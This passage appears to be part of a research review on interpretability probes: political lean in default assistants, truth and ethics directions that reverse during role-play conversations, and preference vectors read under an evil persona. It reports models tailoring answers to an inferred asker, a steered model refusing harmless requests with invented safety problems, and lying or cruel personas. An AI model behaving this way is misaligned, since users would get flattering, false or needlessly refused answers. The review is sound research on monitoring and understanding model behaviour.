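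The default also doesn't look like the judgment of the average American. In Gallup's poll, 57% of adults called changing one's gender morally wrong, and 49% called abortion acceptable while 41% called it wrong. Majorities accepted the death penalty and buying fur, which Republicans are more likely to accept than Democrats. A probe that matched the majority view would give the liberal answer on some of these questions and the conservative answer on others. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked about different actions, but opinions this divided would not easily produce near-universal approval of liberal stances.

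If a moral probe recovers its annotators' judgment, the relevant annotator here might be GPT-5-mini, which wrote the training examples. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that GPT-5 and five other models all leaned left by default. GPT-5-mini and the default Assistant would therefore often agree on contested items, so the no-prompt reading can't be used to tell their judgments apart.

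The lean may have started with the people who wrote the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six training datasets and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In OLMo 3, the pretrained model's positions on eight policy issues correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining data. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta, which makes Llama, also attributes the historical left lean of leading models to the data available on the internet. Meta reports that Llama 4 gives strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3, so a developer can apparently change the default a good deal.

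A study of a different kind of question suggests that later training matters more than pretraining. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made models choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of siding with China to odds of about 18 to 1. These choices are moral judgments of a sort, and they seem to belong to the Assistant. But Bladon and Bent accept that a forced choice may not bring out everything a pretrained model represents. Preferences between countries may also have a different origin from preferences between parties. Ceron and colleagues' results are consistent with both influences, since the later training data was even more slanted than the pretraining data.

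The default may also depend on the model's assumption about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel used 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%, although the prompt didn't tell the models to answer as a conservative. When the prompt gave no identity and the models were asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left lean is partly an adjustment to an imagined academic or pollster. The shift in answers is stronger evidence for this than the models' reports about the asker, because a model might attribute its own answer to the person asking.

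The no-prompt reading fairly indicates what the default Assistant chooses, because the probes and the answers lean the same way. It isn't the model's own evaluation in the more demanding sense, since one sentence about a persona can reverse it. *The Assistant Axis* supports treating the default as a persona like the others, because it found that post-training moves models towards one region of persona space but ties them to it only loosely. Kozlowski and colleagues tested no pretrained models, so their results can't show whether the moral readings leaned the same way before the Assistant existed.

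## Ethics and truth readings that reverse during a conversation

A system prompt can assign a persona, but a persona can also develop during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how this affects fixed probes. They fitted a truth direction and an ethics direction in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B and read each one at successive points in a conversation. Both reversed within three exchanges of a simple game. A more carefully trained truth direction also reversed in longer conversations, but only on the questions those conversations were about.

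### Scoring both answers to a question

The test items are yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A language model wrote them and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct, which stops "Yes" from being right more often than "No". The researchers gave Gemma every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the activations on that last word. The probe, a logistic regression, scores an answer already in the text, whether or not Gemma would have given it.

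Because both answers follow the same conversation, a probe can't distinguish them from the conversation alone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar design for this reason. In the training data for several earlier lie detectors, the system prompt revealed which answers were honest, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues summarise the readings in a margin score:

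margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score (w·x + b), aᵢ⁺ is the true or ethical answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. Suppose there are two ethics questions. One asks whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary without asking (yes), and the other whether it is fine to keep a lost wallet with the owner's address in it (no). With invented scores:

| | Ethical answer, at the start | Other answer, at the start | Ethical answer, later | Other answer, later |
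|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 4 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wallet | 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The margin falls from 7 + 3 = 10 at the start to −2 − 6 = −8 later. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall than the right ones.

The constant b cancels, and so does anything the conversation adds equally to both answers. This matters because in one of the conversations the scores of all the answers drifted towards "false". But a sum can hide differences between questions. If the diary question had stayed at 7 and the wallet question had fallen to −9, the margin would be −2, although only the wallet question had reversed.

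### Opposite day

The user begins the game by announcing that it is opposite day and asking for the opposite of the real answer to every question. In the scripted reply, the model plays along by denying that it is opposite day. In the two examples that follow, the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

The researchers then tested questions they had kept out of the training data. With no conversation, the truth direction cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. The opposite-day instruction weakened the separation considerably, and after the examples the wrong answers scored as more factual than the right ones. The ethics margin also became negative over the same few turns. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers to general factual questions fell too, from 99.0% to 11.8%.

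Playing opposite day doesn't change anyone's moral opinion. Annotators and the default Assistant still condemn theft, and the character playing the game presumably thinks theft is wrong while saying that it is fine. Unlike the liberal and conservative personas, this character doesn't say what it thinks, and the ethics reading followed the reply. This is evidence that this direction doesn't recover the moral judgment of any of the four judges. It doesn't settle what the earlier morality probes recovered, since Kozlowski and colleagues trained theirs on descriptions of actions and took the readings before the reply began.

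Lampinen and colleagues suspect that these directions track something closer to "what behavior the model thinks is correct". Post-training encourages a chat model to answer truthfully and ethically, so under ordinary conditions the answer called for is nearly always the true or ethical one. A probe trained under those conditions could be detecting whether an answer is true or ethical, or whether it is the answer called for.

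Similar evidence comes from other models. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to label statements true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the probes in that study tracked the instructed output rather than the truth.

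### Training a direction to ignore the game

The remedy was to add opposite-day versions of the general factual questions to the training data, with the true answers still labelled true. A variant of the earlier two-number example shows why this should help. Suppose the first activation is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, while the second is 3 for the answer the conversation calls for and −3 for the other. In ordinary conversations, true answers are at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3), so the difference of class means points along (1, 3). On opposite day, a true answer is at (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8.

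If half the training items come from opposite day, the true answers average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The difference is now (2, 0), so the probe gives the second number no weight and ranks true answers higher in both settings. However, adding opposite-day items removes only what reverses on opposite day. A number that stays the same during the game but changes in some other kind of conversation would remain in the probe's direction.

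Lampinen and colleagues applied the remedy only to truth. They tested ethics once more, in an appendix on Qwen3 14B, and the uncorrected ethics direction again reversed on opposite day. The results were noisier, and Qwen answered only 73% to 78% of the ethics questions correctly even without a preceding conversation. These experiments therefore don't show whether Gemma has an ethics direction that doesn't reverse during the game, or how any ethics direction would behave in a longer conversation.

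Ying and colleagues come a little closer to a test on ethics. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement, including verdicts ("This is wrong" or "This is not wrong") on short scenarios from ETHICS. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then tested them on factual statements that followed the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labelled the true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones, so a probe that tracked truth would score an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the requested answer would score near 1. The AUROC was about 0.55, so the instruction seems to have mostly erased the separation between true and false statements without reversing it. That resembles Gemma's readings after the opposite-day instruction and before the examples.

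Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on each one, including the dishonest-person statements. For those statements, they trained the probe to follow the request, whereas the Gemma researchers trained theirs to ignore it. Both methods produced a usable direction, which suggests that models represent the true answer and the requested answer at the same time, and that the labels determine which one a probe recovers. It is unknown whether this holds for moral verdicts, because the dishonest-person statements were all factual.

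### Conversations that change the answers

Lampinen and colleagues next used the corrected truth direction in two long conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, and the researchers simply presented the model's lines as Gemma's own earlier turns. Its accuracy afterwards depended on the topic:

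| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The margin for general questions again stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions on each conversation's topic became negative. The answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) is disputed, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case of a truth reading going wrong.

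In these conversations, the reading changed with the current persona's position, while the researchers' answer key and the default Assistant's position stayed the same. A character who calls itself a god, unlike one playing opposite day, isn't supposed to be saying the reverse of what it thinks. A direction that tracked the persona's sincere view would therefore be unaffected by opposite day but change with the character, as the corrected direction did. However, the uncorrected direction reversed with the character in much the same way, and the corrected one could still be tracking the expected answer in a form that opposite day doesn't affect.

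The reversal was present from the layer where truth first became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted through the later layers, so choosing a different layer would not have avoided it. In the quirky models, by contrast, the choice of layer had mattered.

The reversal depends on the claims appearing as Gemma's side of the conversation, not on Gemma having written them. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the readings reversed in a similar way to when another model had written them.

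In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings began to swing back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The readings would have stayed constant if the probe recovered either the annotators' view or an evaluation that the model keeps across personas. If one side had persuaded the model, they would have settled on that side. Of the four judges, only the current persona changes sides that often.

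The readings could also recover quickly. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic. The model then criticises its earlier claims. This moved the readings on chakras questions a long way back towards the correct answers, though the margin didn't become positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a weaker reading need not mean that the answers have got worse.

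Reversals were also somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version's readings hardly changed on the conversation's topic. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may just be worse at using what came earlier in the conversation. Its stable readings therefore don't necessarily show that it has a firm view of its own.

The main experiments read activations on an existing answer, so they can't show whether the directions cause the model to choose it. To test this by steering, the researchers fitted a separate direction on the token before the answer. With no conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say no to chakras questions, while the effect on consciousness questions was similar with and without the conversation.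 So even if a model's "own evaluation" means whatever causes its answers, a direction that drives an answer in one context may drive the opposite answer in another.

### Playing a role and telling a story

A conversation about chakras gives the model a part to play, but it also fills the context with claims about chakras. To separate the two effects, Lampinen and colleagues had the model write a science-fiction story at the user's request, then tested questions on the story's subject. After a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings barely changed. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations in which the model played a part.

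This is the best evidence in the study that the truth direction follows the current persona and not just any viewpoint in the text. The story about the conscious model contains a character who would say yes to questions about its experience. But when the user asks such a question afterwards, the assistant that wrote the story answers, and it has no reason to agree with its character. Readings from emotion directions in Claude similarly depended on who was speaking at the time.

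The comparison has weaknesses. It used only two stories, each told in a single exchange, while the conversations built up over many turns. The researchers also questioned only the storyteller, not a character in the story. If another character had asked the fictional Gemma whether it was conscious, its "Yes" might have scored as true, which would suggest that the direction follows whoever is answering, including a fictional character. If the "Yes" had still scored as false, the direction would be tied more closely to the Assistant's own turn.

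A moral version would also need an ethics direction. The model could write a story with a thief as its hero in one conversation and speak as the thief in another. When asked afterwards whether stealing is wrong, it should answer differently in the two conversations. Only a probe that follows the persona should reverse when the model speaks as the thief but not when it writes the story.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation for their results and take the swings during the argument as evidence against a deeper change in the model's knowledge. But they did not establish what causes the reversals. They add that asking the question may itself alter the role the model is playing.

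### Readings that change without a persona

Context can change a truth reading even when it gives the model no part to play. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before proposed answers to school science questions. A premise might be "December is during the winter for New York", and the text says that it is correct or incorrect. The researchers trained probes on answers without premises, then applied them to answers with premises. For a logistic regression probe in Llama 2 7B, the average probabilities of "true" were:

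| | Text affirms the premise | Text denies the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The premise supports the answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| The premise contradicts the answer | 0.24 | 0.41 |

So the probe responds to what the context asserts, but also to context that should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues measured the size of the change from an irrelevant premise and divided it by the size of the change from the real one. The ratio was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for strings of random characters. Training the probe with premises present lowered these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52.

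A reading might therefore change after a long conversation partly because there is more text. Length can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, because the same conversations barely changed the readings for general questions but reversed them for questions about the topics discussed.

A more serious alternative to the role-play explanation is that the model treats earlier statements as premises. Schouten and colleagues distinguish beliefs that ignore the context, beliefs that take its assertions as given, and beliefs that depend on whether the model itself considers those assertions true. They found that the later layers of the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B reacted more to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise, which they interpreted as a greater tendency to accept earlier assertions. If a model repeatedly says that it is conscious, it may treat those statements as premises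 for its next answer. This would explain why readings reverse only for questions on the conversation's topic, and why replayed lines also produce the reversal. It might also explain the results with stories, since fiction doesn't assert its claims as facts. The argument between two copies is harder to explain this way, because both sides' claims remain in the text, unless the model gives much more weight to the most recent ones.

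This rival explanation matters even more for moral questions, because a new fact can properly change a verdict. If the man who took his neighbour's plums mentions that she had told him to help himself, every judge should now call the act acceptable. A moral reading that changes during a conversation may reflect what the model has learned about the act rather than a change in whose judgment the reading represents.

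Asking a model to evaluate a statement, without supplying new facts or a role, can also change the direction that a truth probe learns. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were almost at right angles for simple facts about cities. Directions from differently worded questions were very similar, so asking for an evaluation mattered much more than the wording. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at certain layers when the question came first.

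However, two directions at right angles can still sort items similarly. Ying and colleagues note that activations vary along relatively few directions, so the ordinary cosine gives too much weight to differences that hardly affect any score. When they weighted the cosine by how much the test activations varied, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The near-right angles between directions are therefore weaker evidence of a changed reading than the loss of accuracy is.

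Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the movement one statement at a time. They asked a model to support or refute a statement, and subtracted its activations before the false completion from those before the true one. This gives a truth vector v for that statement, which they calculated with and without added context:

θ = arccos[(v_context · v_alone) / (|v_context| |v_alone|)]

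relative magnitude = |v_context|² / |v_alone|²

The angle θ shows how far the context turns the vector, and the relative magnitude shows whether the context moves true and false further apart. The margin score for one question is w·v, or |w| |v| cos α, where α is the angle between the probe's direction w and the question's truth vector v. Lengthening v just enlarges the margin, so the conversation can reverse it only by turning v more than 90 degrees away from w.

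Across four models and eight datasets, truth vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them became much smaller in the middle layers, then levelled off or grew again. In the final layer, the relative magnitude ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, so context usually changed the separation only modestly. Contexts that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than contexts that agreed with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory contexts turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did, while agreeing contexts turned it anywhere from 2 degrees more to 10 degrees less than random text.

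The chakras conversation also contradicts what Gemma would otherwise say, so a large turn in the truth vector there would fit this pattern. But Adarsh and colleagues calculated a new truth vector for each context and did not apply a fixed probe. They also found that neither the angle nor the magnitude consistently predicted changes in the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False". A truth vector can evidently turn substantially without a matching change in the model's answer, whereas in Gemma's conversations the readings and answers reversed together.

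## A preference direction read under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on choices that Gemma 3 27B made itself, whereas the ethics and truth probes that reversed during Gemma's conversations were trained on labels from other sources. Given two tasks, the model picked one and did it, and thousands of such choices showed which tasks it favoured. Human raters supplied none of the labels, so this probe, unlike the moral probes fitted to human ratings, had no typical annotator's judgments to reproduce. The model made these choices as the default Assistant, and Gilg and colleagues then applied the same probe while the model played a man who enjoys cruelty.

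### How choices become utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method by asking 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A single ranking makes sense only if these choices rarely form cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

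Gilg and colleagues gave the model tasks to choose from instead of states of the world. The model had to name its choice at the start of its reply and then complete that task. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes a pool of 10,000 tasks, including requests from real ChatGPT users, routine instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that pressure a model to do something ethically doubtful.

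A model doesn't always choose the same way when it sees a pair twice, so the method treats each task's utility as varying from one choice to the next. In a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of task x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The earlier report uses a simpler version, Φ(μ_A − μ_B), in which every task's utility varies equally. If two tasks have the same mean utility, the language model picks each half the time. A difference of 1 gives the task with the higher mean an 84% chance of being picked, and a difference of 2 gives it 98%. Fitting the utility model means finding the values of μ that best match the observed choices.

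The 10,000 tasks form about 50 million possible pairs, but the researchers ran only about 15 comparisons per task, concentrating on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and on tasks with few comparisons so far. When they repeated the whole procedure three times, the new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

These utilities have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every μ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A task's utility shows how it ranks against other tasks, but not whether the model would willingly do it, since the model picks one task even when both are repellent.

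### From utilities to a preference vector

The probe then has to predict a task's utility from activations. Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses w and b to make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b − μᵢ)² + λ|w|²

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training tasks. The resulting direction w is the preference vector.

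The activations xᵢ come from a prompt that contains only task i, with no alternative and no mention of choosing, so a reading can't just reflect which of two tasks the model is about to name. In Gemma, the researchers took the activations from the token that closes the user's message. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

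### Does the vector describe tasks or evaluate them?

Gemma tends to choose mathematics problems, so a probe could predict some of its choices from a descriptive representation of a task's topic. An evaluative representation must track the model's preferences and, by the earlier report's standard, also play some part in the choice. Gilg and colleagues tested for the difference by leaving out topics, changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same, and steering the model.

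Testing a probe on topics absent from its training data makes it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising topics. In the earlier report, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 on such topics. A probe on a small text encoder, a separate network that converts a text into numbers summarising its content, reached 0.35. A reader objected that this encoder was too small for a fair comparison, and a probe on a much larger one did almost as well as a probe on the pretrained version of Gemma, which had reached 0.63. The content of a task therefore explains a good deal of its utility, though the chat model's activations predict it better.

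The tests that hold the task fixed are more convincing. For example, a system prompt states that the model hates cheese, and the task is a math problem about cheese. Prompts like this changed how often the model chose such tasks, and the changes in the probe's readings correlated with the changes in the model's choices at 0.86. In a subtler version, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in one sentence, about whether the character was fascinated or bored by a subject. In comparisons between the two, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. A probe that only detected a task's topic should have missed the change.

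Steering had a large effect in Gemma but a small one in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activations on one task's words and subtracted it on the other's. Reversing the signs changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. They chose the range of steering strengths partly after seeing results, so the exact size of the effect is exploratory. The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points with a probe from layer 31. Steering worked best in layers 17 to 26, before the layers where the preference is easiest to read. In Qwen, the corresponding change was 0.06 in a pilot with ten pairs.

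Removing the vector from Gemma's activations also had little effect, leaving 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. Removing random directions changed more of them. The vector can therefore control Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for them. It could still count as part of Gemma's "own evaluation" in the causal sense of that term.

### Harmful requests become preferable

The system prompt for the evil persona, Damien Kross, describes a man with no redeeming qualities who takes pleasure in suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues kept the Assistant-trained probe fixed and compared about 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites. In the clearest result, they read the probe at the end of text they had inserted as Gemma's own turn.

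Harmful items scored 4.52 below benign ones under the default Assistant, but 1.15 above them under the evil persona. The scores did not reverse for a probe trained on the same utilities with the larger text encoder. So a summary of the text's content, even with the persona's description included, was not enough to produce the reversal.

The person making a harmful request wants it fulfilled whichever persona the model is playing. A typical annotator would still condemn it, and the default Assistant would still avoid it. Of the four judges, only the current persona has changed its attitude, so the reversal is evidence that the direction reflects that persona's judgment. Moral probes gave similar evidence under the liberal and conservative personas.

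The clean reversal appeared only in Gemma, at that position in the text. The gap between harmful and benign items shrank without changing sign at the end of the user's message in both models and at the end of the inserted reply in Qwen. The shrinkage alone is weak evidence about the evil persona's tastes, because the gap also narrowed under Aura, an AI character who believes it has an inner life and has no fondness for harm.

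Even in Gemma, the evil persona's preference for harmful items was only about a quarter as strong as the Assistant's preference for benign ones. One reason may be that Gemma had not fully adopted the persona. When asked under the evil prompt what makes a meaningful life, Gemma said it was a harmless AI assistant and declined to play the part. When the researchers steered it along the preference vector, it answered as Kross and praised betrayal and misfortune. The same steering never made the default Assistant sound evil. Steering seems to strengthen the attitude of whichever character is speaking, as one would expect of an evaluative vector without fixed content.

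The vector also separated items that are not tasks. For factual claims within both models' knowledge, Gemma's readings averaged 1.9 standard deviations higher for true claims than for false ones. Under a persona who lies compulsively and finds accuracy disgusting, the difference reversed to −1.84. For statements of political opinion, partisan personas reversed Qwen's readings. In Gemma, the Democratic persona produced a large difference and the Republican one almost none.

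A direction trained on choices between tasks evidently picks up more than a preference for certain tasks. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* offers one explanation, since its Valence-Assent Axis represents both what is good and what is true. Interventions in that study suggest that the axis can also steer a model towards reasons that fit its evaluation, even at the expense of factual accuracy. If the preference vector overlaps with this axis, a high reading on a harmful request might reflect the persona's preference for the task or a more general assent to the text it is given.

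### What a correlation of +0.243 rules out

The reversal compares two large groups of items. Ranking individual tasks for a persona the probe wasn't trained on is a harder test. Gilg and colleagues clustered a larger set of personas by their preferences and chose six with clearly different tastes: Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They measured choices over 6,000 tasks separately for each persona and for the default Assistant, and kept 1,000 of the tasks for testing.

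The evil persona tended slightly to dislike the tasks the Assistant liked, with a correlation of −0.146 between their utilities. Yet when the model played the evil persona, the predictions of the Assistant-trained probe correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243.

To see why this matters, suppose the probe always reported what the Assistant would want, with some random error. Its readings would then be related to the evil persona's utilities only through the Assistant's, and the correlations would multiply:

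r(readings, evil) = r(readings, Assistant) × r(Assistant, evil)

The last term is −0.146, so a probe that recovered the Assistant's utilities perfectly would get that score, and a noisier one would score between that and zero. Random error cannot make the result positive, so some of the probe's information must match the evil persona's preferences independently of the Assistant's.

Still, a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. If readings and utilities both followed bell curves, the probe would put 58% of random pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

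Gilg and colleagues compare each transfer result with the correlation between the two personas' utilities, and the probe scored higher than this baseline in all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona. For the evil persona, the baseline is easy to beat because it is −0.146, and a probe with random readings would score about zero. Zero is the relevant baseline here, and the probe's score of +0.243 is modestly above it.

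The result is also fragile. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an Assistant-trained probe predicted the preferences of the same Damien Kross at −0.16, about what a probe for the Assistant's own preferences would score. The Assistant-trained probe used a neighbouring layer and the next token. Gilg and colleagues later found that such changes make little difference to the readings, so it isn't clear why the sign changed. Information about Kross's preferences was present in the earlier experiment too, since a probe trained on a milder villain's choices predicted Kross's at 0.68, although two villains presumably like many of the same tasks.

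Another analysis suggests that a transferred probe reflects a mixture of two personas' preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked at 30 combinations of training persona and current persona in which neither was the Assistant. On average, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona that had supplied the training choices (0.67) than with those of the persona the model was playing (0.43). A related analysis that included Assistant-trained probes found almost as strong a pull toward the training persona. So the Assistant's preferences probably explain a good part of these readings, but they don't explain all of them.

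This pull makes sense if the probe combines an evaluative signal with descriptive ones. The slacker likes quick tasks, so a probe trained on his choices can do well by detecting how much effort a task requires. That probe was the most accurate on its own persona and the worst at predicting the others. The contrarian's preferences are harder to reduce to a simple property of the task, and his probe was the least accurate on its own persona and the best at predicting the others.

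Mixing personas in the training data should make the descriptive shortcuts less useful, just as adding opposite-day examples helped with truth. Training on 2,000 tasks drawn from four personas, instead of 2,000 from one, raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

### No preference beneath the personas

If one agent lies behind all the personas, as some theories hold, its preferences might leave a trace in the probe's readings for every persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for a trace of the Assistant's preferences. For each pair of training persona and current persona, they removed from the probe's predictions whatever those two personas' preferences could explain, then checked whose preferences the remainder resembled.

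The remainder correlated most strongly with the mathematician's preferences. The Assistant's came second, within the margin of error of Aura's and the strategist's, and only the evil persona's correlated negatively. So the Assistant's preferences did not underlie the other personas' preferences in any special way.

This search could find a common preference only if it resembled one of the seven profiles, so it might miss an underlying agent with tastes unlike any of theirs. But a strong preference shared by every persona should also show up in their choices, and no two personas' utilities correlated above 0.51. Kross's utilities correlated negatively with those of several other personas.

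Tedium might be a better place than the Assistant's overall tastes to look for a preference that survives a change of character. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. The models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with training a model to be a helpful assistant. They didn't give the models other personas, so their results don't show whether the dislike of tedium would persist under one.

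Training can also install a persona in the weights, without a prompt. Gilg and colleagues retrained Qwen as a sadist that chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. A probe trained on the original Assistant's choices predicted the Assistant's preferences well (0.94) but not the sadist's (−0.10). A probe trained on the sadist's choices likewise predicted the sadist's preferences well (0.71) but not the Assistant's (+0.05). If the two personas used a common representation of preference, one would expect the probes to transfer much better.

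The results were more encouraging for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers applied a probe from the standard chat model to 11 versions that other developers had trained to be sarcastic, remorseful, loving and so on. The probe predicted every version's preferences better than the standard model's own preferences did. The largest gain was for a version that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Its preferences correlated at −0.14 with the standard model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. The 0.25 is somewhat inflated because the researchers used whichever of five layers worked best for each version. The sadist experiment used a different model and a different kind of retraining, and either could explain the difference in results.

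Gilg and colleagues have softened their conclusion. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In a later version, they write that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas they tested. The later wording fits the evidence better, especially given the retrained sadist.

### Could the vector be tracking compliance?

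The default Assistant tends to refuse harmful requests, while Kross would carry them out. The preference vector might therefore represent how ready the model is to comply rather than any evaluation of the task. Reading the probe from single-task prompts doesn't rule this out, because the model still has to decide whether to do the task.

Some evidence suggests that before Gemma replies, it stores at least part of such decisions at the token closing the user's message, where the probe reads them. In prompts with two tasks, Gilg and colleagues copied the activations at that token from one prompt into another with the tasks in the opposite order. The model's choice flipped in 57% of cases.

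The best evidence against the compliance explanation comes from steering Gemma on open-ended requests. When steered strongly in the negative direction, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety problems to justify the refusals. When steered strongly in the positive direction, it stated its own preferences and turned down some work as beneath it. If the vector represented compliance, positive steering should have made Gemma more obliging.

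These are a few examples near the strength at which Gemma's text starts to become incoherent, so they are weak evidence on their own. Gemma's rating of its own willingness also rose steadily, from 0 to 12 on a scale that ended at 10, as it would if the vector tracked willingness. But the cheese and biography tests support the same conclusion as the refusals. Gemma would presumably solve a problem about cheese whether or not a prompt had told it to hate cheese, yet the reading changed.

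It is harder to rule out that the vector represents what the model was told to favor instead of what the character likes, because a system prompt that says "You hate cheese" can work as an instruction to avoid cheese. The truth tests make this more plausible. Besides the compulsive liar, the researchers used a prompt that only ordered the model to state the opposite of every fact, and they report that the lying personas reversed Gemma's readings. An order to lie doesn't give a character a preference for falsehood, so if the order alone has the same effect as the liar's personality, the vector resembles the Gemma directions that reversed on opposite day.

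The character-trained versions of Llama are the best counterexample, because no system prompt specified their preferences. But the model retrained as a sadist also had its persona in the weights, and the transfer nearly vanished in that model.

### Liking a task and judging an act

Even if the vector does track the current persona's preferences, preferences differ from moral judgments. Gemma's top-ranked tasks include a comic story set in the world of the television series *Outlander*, and its lowest-ranked ones include advice on bribing employees to leak information. The lowest rankings seem to reflect moral objections, but the highest mostly reflect taste.

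Wang and colleagues show how far the two can come apart. They had models choose between questions and answer the one they picked, then estimated how much each feature of a question counted with the others held constant. They report the effects on the Elo scale, which translates into how often a comparable question without the feature would win:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Wins for a comparable question without it |
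|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 93% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 86% |
| High risk that the answer causes harm | −120 | 67% |

Harm affected the models' preferences less than obscenity or an awkward truth did. Wang and colleagues had screened harmful questions out of their main source, which may have weakened the effect of harm. They also didn't test Gemma 3 or the Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues used. But across all 20 models, requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations were among the least popular kinds of question. In a separate test with professional tasks, real estate work was also unpopular.

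The preference vector concerns what the model is about to do for the user, whereas the morality probes concern what somebody in the text has already done. If the man who took his neighbour's plums asked a model whether he had done wrong, the vector might give a low reading because the model dislikes being asked, because it disapproves of the theft, or because it expects that he won't like the answer. A request for a funny poem about stealing plums might score high even if the model thought the theft was wrong.

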